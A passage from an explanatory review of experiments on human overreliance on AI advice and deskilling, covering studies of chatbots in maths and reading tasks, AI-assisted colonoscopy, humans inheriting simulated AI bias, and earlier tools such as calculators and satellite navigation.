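One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that do this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that asked people for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the advice did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited more. The results from Yu and colleagues suggest that people value an AI mainly because it makes work feel easier. If so, they will probably avoid a design that requires more effort.

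Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, tested the effect of rewards and feedback. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after every question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers. Because the same group received both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

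Rewards and feedback also changed the break-even point, which follows from the accuracy figures in each condition.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People with rewards and feedback did better in every column, but their scores improved most without AI. Wrong answers from the chatbot therefore lowered their scores more, relative to working alone, than they lowered other participants' scores, even though this group rejected more of the mistakes. The thresholds for the third experiment are rough because each person answered only one question without AI. The uncertainty in that score alone means the 53% figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 71%.

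Feedback like this is only possible when somebody knows the right answer. A teacher can give it on exercises, but nobody can give it on a forecast until the outcome is known. People can check the AI's answers themselves, but this takes time. If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who checks every answer makes 20 checks for each error found. Shaw and Nave suggest that AI systems could show how uncertain their answers are, which would let people check only the doubtful ones. They didn't test this, and it would help only if the stated uncertainty was higher for wrong answers.

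## Does ability fall once the AI is taken away?

People who do badly after losing an AI adviser may have lost skill they once had (deskilling), or they may have missed the chance to learn. Telling these apart requires three groups, all tested before and after: one practises with AI, one practises alone, and one does something unrelated. If the AI users score lower than the people who practised alone but about the same as those who didn't practise, they missed out on learning. If they score lower than those who didn't practise, using the AI made them worse. None of the experiments below included a group that didn't practise, but they are still better evidence than the small fourth session run by Kosmyna and colleagues.

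### Ten minutes with GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem.

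| People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 controls, so the control group probably lost many of its weakest members. If none of the dropped people would have solved any of the final problems, the full groups would have scored about 55% with earlier AI access and 54% without it. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the exclusions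 alone could have produced the gap.

The second experiment fixed this with a short pretest given to everyone before the AI appeared. Liu and colleagues based their exclusions on the pretest and dropped similar shares of both groups. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, then removed it before the final problems. The gap in solving shrank to six points, which is small but unlikely to be chance, while the difference in skipping could be chance. The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test, and showed clear differences in both solving and skipping.

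Skipped problems counted as wrong answers. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping is about half the size of the difference in solving, so up to half of the apparent loss of ability may come from people who didn't try. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence, but pay did not depend on accuracy, and participants were told this. Someone who has spent ten minutes copying answers for a fixed fee has little reason to start working when the AI is taken away, and might do better in an exam or at work.

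The control group also had more practice. Controls worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three final problems exactly repeated an earlier one. In the second experiment, controls did about as well on the final problems as on the easier pretest, while the AI group's score fell by about four points. This looks more like missed learning than deskilling, because the AI users didn't improve quite enough to keep up with the harder problems, as controls did. Liu and colleagues accept that their findings show "at minimum" that AI displaces practice.

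Practice is a less obvious explanation for the reading result, since five questions can't improve anyone's reading much, though people could get used to the questions' similar format. The control group also had a panel of test-taking tips that the AI group lacked.

Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who reported not using the AI solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that the effect depends on how it is used. The 37 non-users worked alone, as the controls did, yet scored 12 percentage points higher. An AI they ignored can't have taught them anything, so people who turn down an AI are probably more able or more motivated to begin with, though 37 is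 a small sample. Similar differences between people could explain why those who asked for answers did worst. All the groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it was a poor measure of who would persevere with harder ones.

Everyone took the final test within minutes of losing the AI, so none of the three experiments can show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

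### Learning something new with an AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly a thousand high-school students in ordinary maths lessons for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, later published in PNAS. The school was in Turkey, and the experiment took up four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4, that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions.

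Students scored 48% higher on the practice problems with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. These are relative differences, so a 48% increase raises a score of 30 to about 44. When the students then worked without AI, those who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

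These students were still learning the material and the comparison group had practised it, so this is missed learning. It is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' comparison of answers with hints, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the versions students used. It also shows that assisted work can be a misleading measure of learning. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have concluded that the plain chatbot worked very well.

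Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid people for correct answers. Their 124 participants put six objects in order by following logical clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The researchers varied the deduction at random so they could compare people who had no AI, AI with a large deduction, and AI with a small deduction.

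Nearly everyone got better at the puzzles, and in the final phase all three groups were about equally accurate. People who had had cheap AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none. The randomized comparison therefore shows a loss of speed but not of accuracy. Accuracy may have held up because participants were paid for correct answers, or because the AI gave out one position at a time, which is closer to a hint than to a full solution.

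Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help improved more. The number of requests did not predict improvement. These results fit the view that people can use AI often without harm as long as they think first, but the link between working first and improvement is a correlation, and quick learners may just need help later in a task.

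In another experiment, students learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half the computer labs, chosen at random, allowed AI. Students then took a test without any help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, both without help.

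Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their second essays were also better in style and relevance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and more of them were in the AI group, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

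The most likely reason the results differ from those at the Turkish school is what the AI did for the students. In the maths lessons, the plain chatbot could solve the same problems that students later had to solve alone. In this study, students most often asked for explanations, and the AI mostly took over drafting. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, which is useful preparation for a test of knowledge. Those who had the AI draft for them produced better essays at first, but that advantage was gone a week later. Those who used it to explain things kept their gains on the test. However, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain these results.

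The evidence on learning at work is also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) as evidence that AI helped customer-support agents learn. They also cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on an unaided test. Customer support closely resembles taking AI advice, since an agent can read a suggested reply, decide whether to use it and see how the customer responds. New agents may learn from good suggestions as examples. An engineer who lets an AI write the code gets a working program without having to understand the library.

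### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems advise the doctor by marking suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI assistance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 procedures after it. The drop was six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

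Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure also didn't fall reliably, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

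*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change from the first phase to the last in either group.

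This is less reassuring than it seems. The result for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow for a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. The AI also didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could hide a loss of ability. Some of them performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

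Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less widely when it is missing, then recover once they know it isn't coming back. Pedersen and colleagues cite eye-tracking research which found that doctors' eyes move less when the AI is on. If this explanation is right, the problem is attention, much as in the flight simulators, and the doctors keep their underlying skill.

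Other colonoscopy studies are more favourable to AI. Okumura and colleagues, also cited in the Norwegian paper, saw no decline in unaided detection over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

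Pilots have used automation for much longer than people have used AI advisers. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Casner and others (2014) showing that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Bainbridge had predicted that both kinds of skill would decline. If thinking skills are the more fragile ones, that is a concern for users of AI advisers, because the work they hand over is almost entirely thinking.

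### Picking up the AI's mistakes

An adviser could also damage judgment by teaching people its own errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images made of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority, and people working alone rarely got it wrong. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images and wrong advice on the other ten, which were all 40% dark and 60% light.

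In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misjudged 35% of these images, compared with 6% for those without it. After the AI was removed, its former users still misjudged 18%, while the people who had never had it misjudged 5%. In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only slightly after the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%.

Some people seem to have adopted a new rule, which would explain this better than carelessness does. Images that were 60% dark and 40% light were just as close to an even split, but the AI had judged them correctly, and its former users got only 1% or 2% of them wrong. On new images that were exactly half dark and half light, former users gave the answer that matched the AI's bias 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who had never had the AI.

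The participants had learned the original rule only minutes earlier, for a disease that doesn't exist, so they had little reason to trust themselves over the AI. A radiologist with years of experience may be harder to mislead. But practice within the experiment gave no protection. Half the people in the later experiment did the task alone first, and they misjudged 7% of the critical images alone and 37% once the AI was introduced.

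The same two researchers have since repeated the effect and tested whether a warning reduces it. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, some participants first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the second of three experiments, people who had not read the warning misjudged about 28% of the critical images after the AI was removed, compared with about 14% for those who had. The warning did not reliably stop people from extending the error to the ambiguous images. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI made more errors overall than people who never had, even if they had read the warning. Still, the warning worked better than Skitka's "Verify" label beside each recommendation, perhaps because people read a separate screen at the start but stop noticing a label they see every time.

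Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated this exact test. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found a related effect in its experiments, where people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased themselves.

### Calculators, computers and satellite navigation

People have had similar worries about earlier tools, and the evidence on those tools is mostly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues describe two meta-analyses of calculator use in school, one covering 79 studies (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) and the other 54 (Ellington, 2003). Both found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

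Studies of calculators apply only partly to AI advisers. A calculator carries out a step that the student has already chosen, and the student still has to work out which numbers to enter and whether the result makes sense. A chatbot can solve the whole problem, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The calculator studies are good evidence about a student who sets up an equation and asks a chatbot only to do the arithmetic, because that student is using it like a calculator.

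Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults. People who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, the opposite of what we would expect if technology generally caused mental decline. But healthier and better-educated people are more likely to use computers, and people whose memory is failing may stop using them. The technology studied also mostly did not give advice, and activities like sending email and looking things up may take more thought than whatever they replaced. Finally, cognitive impairment is a medical outcome, and someone could lose the ability to write a good argument without being anywhere near impaired in that sense.

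Satellite navigation is the older tool most like an AI adviser, since it recommends a route but leaves the driver in control. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), also cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that habitual users had worse spatial memory and that their memory declined more steeply over three years. This is still a correlation, but measuring people twice makes it somewhat harder to argue that those with a poor sense of direction simply used navigation more.
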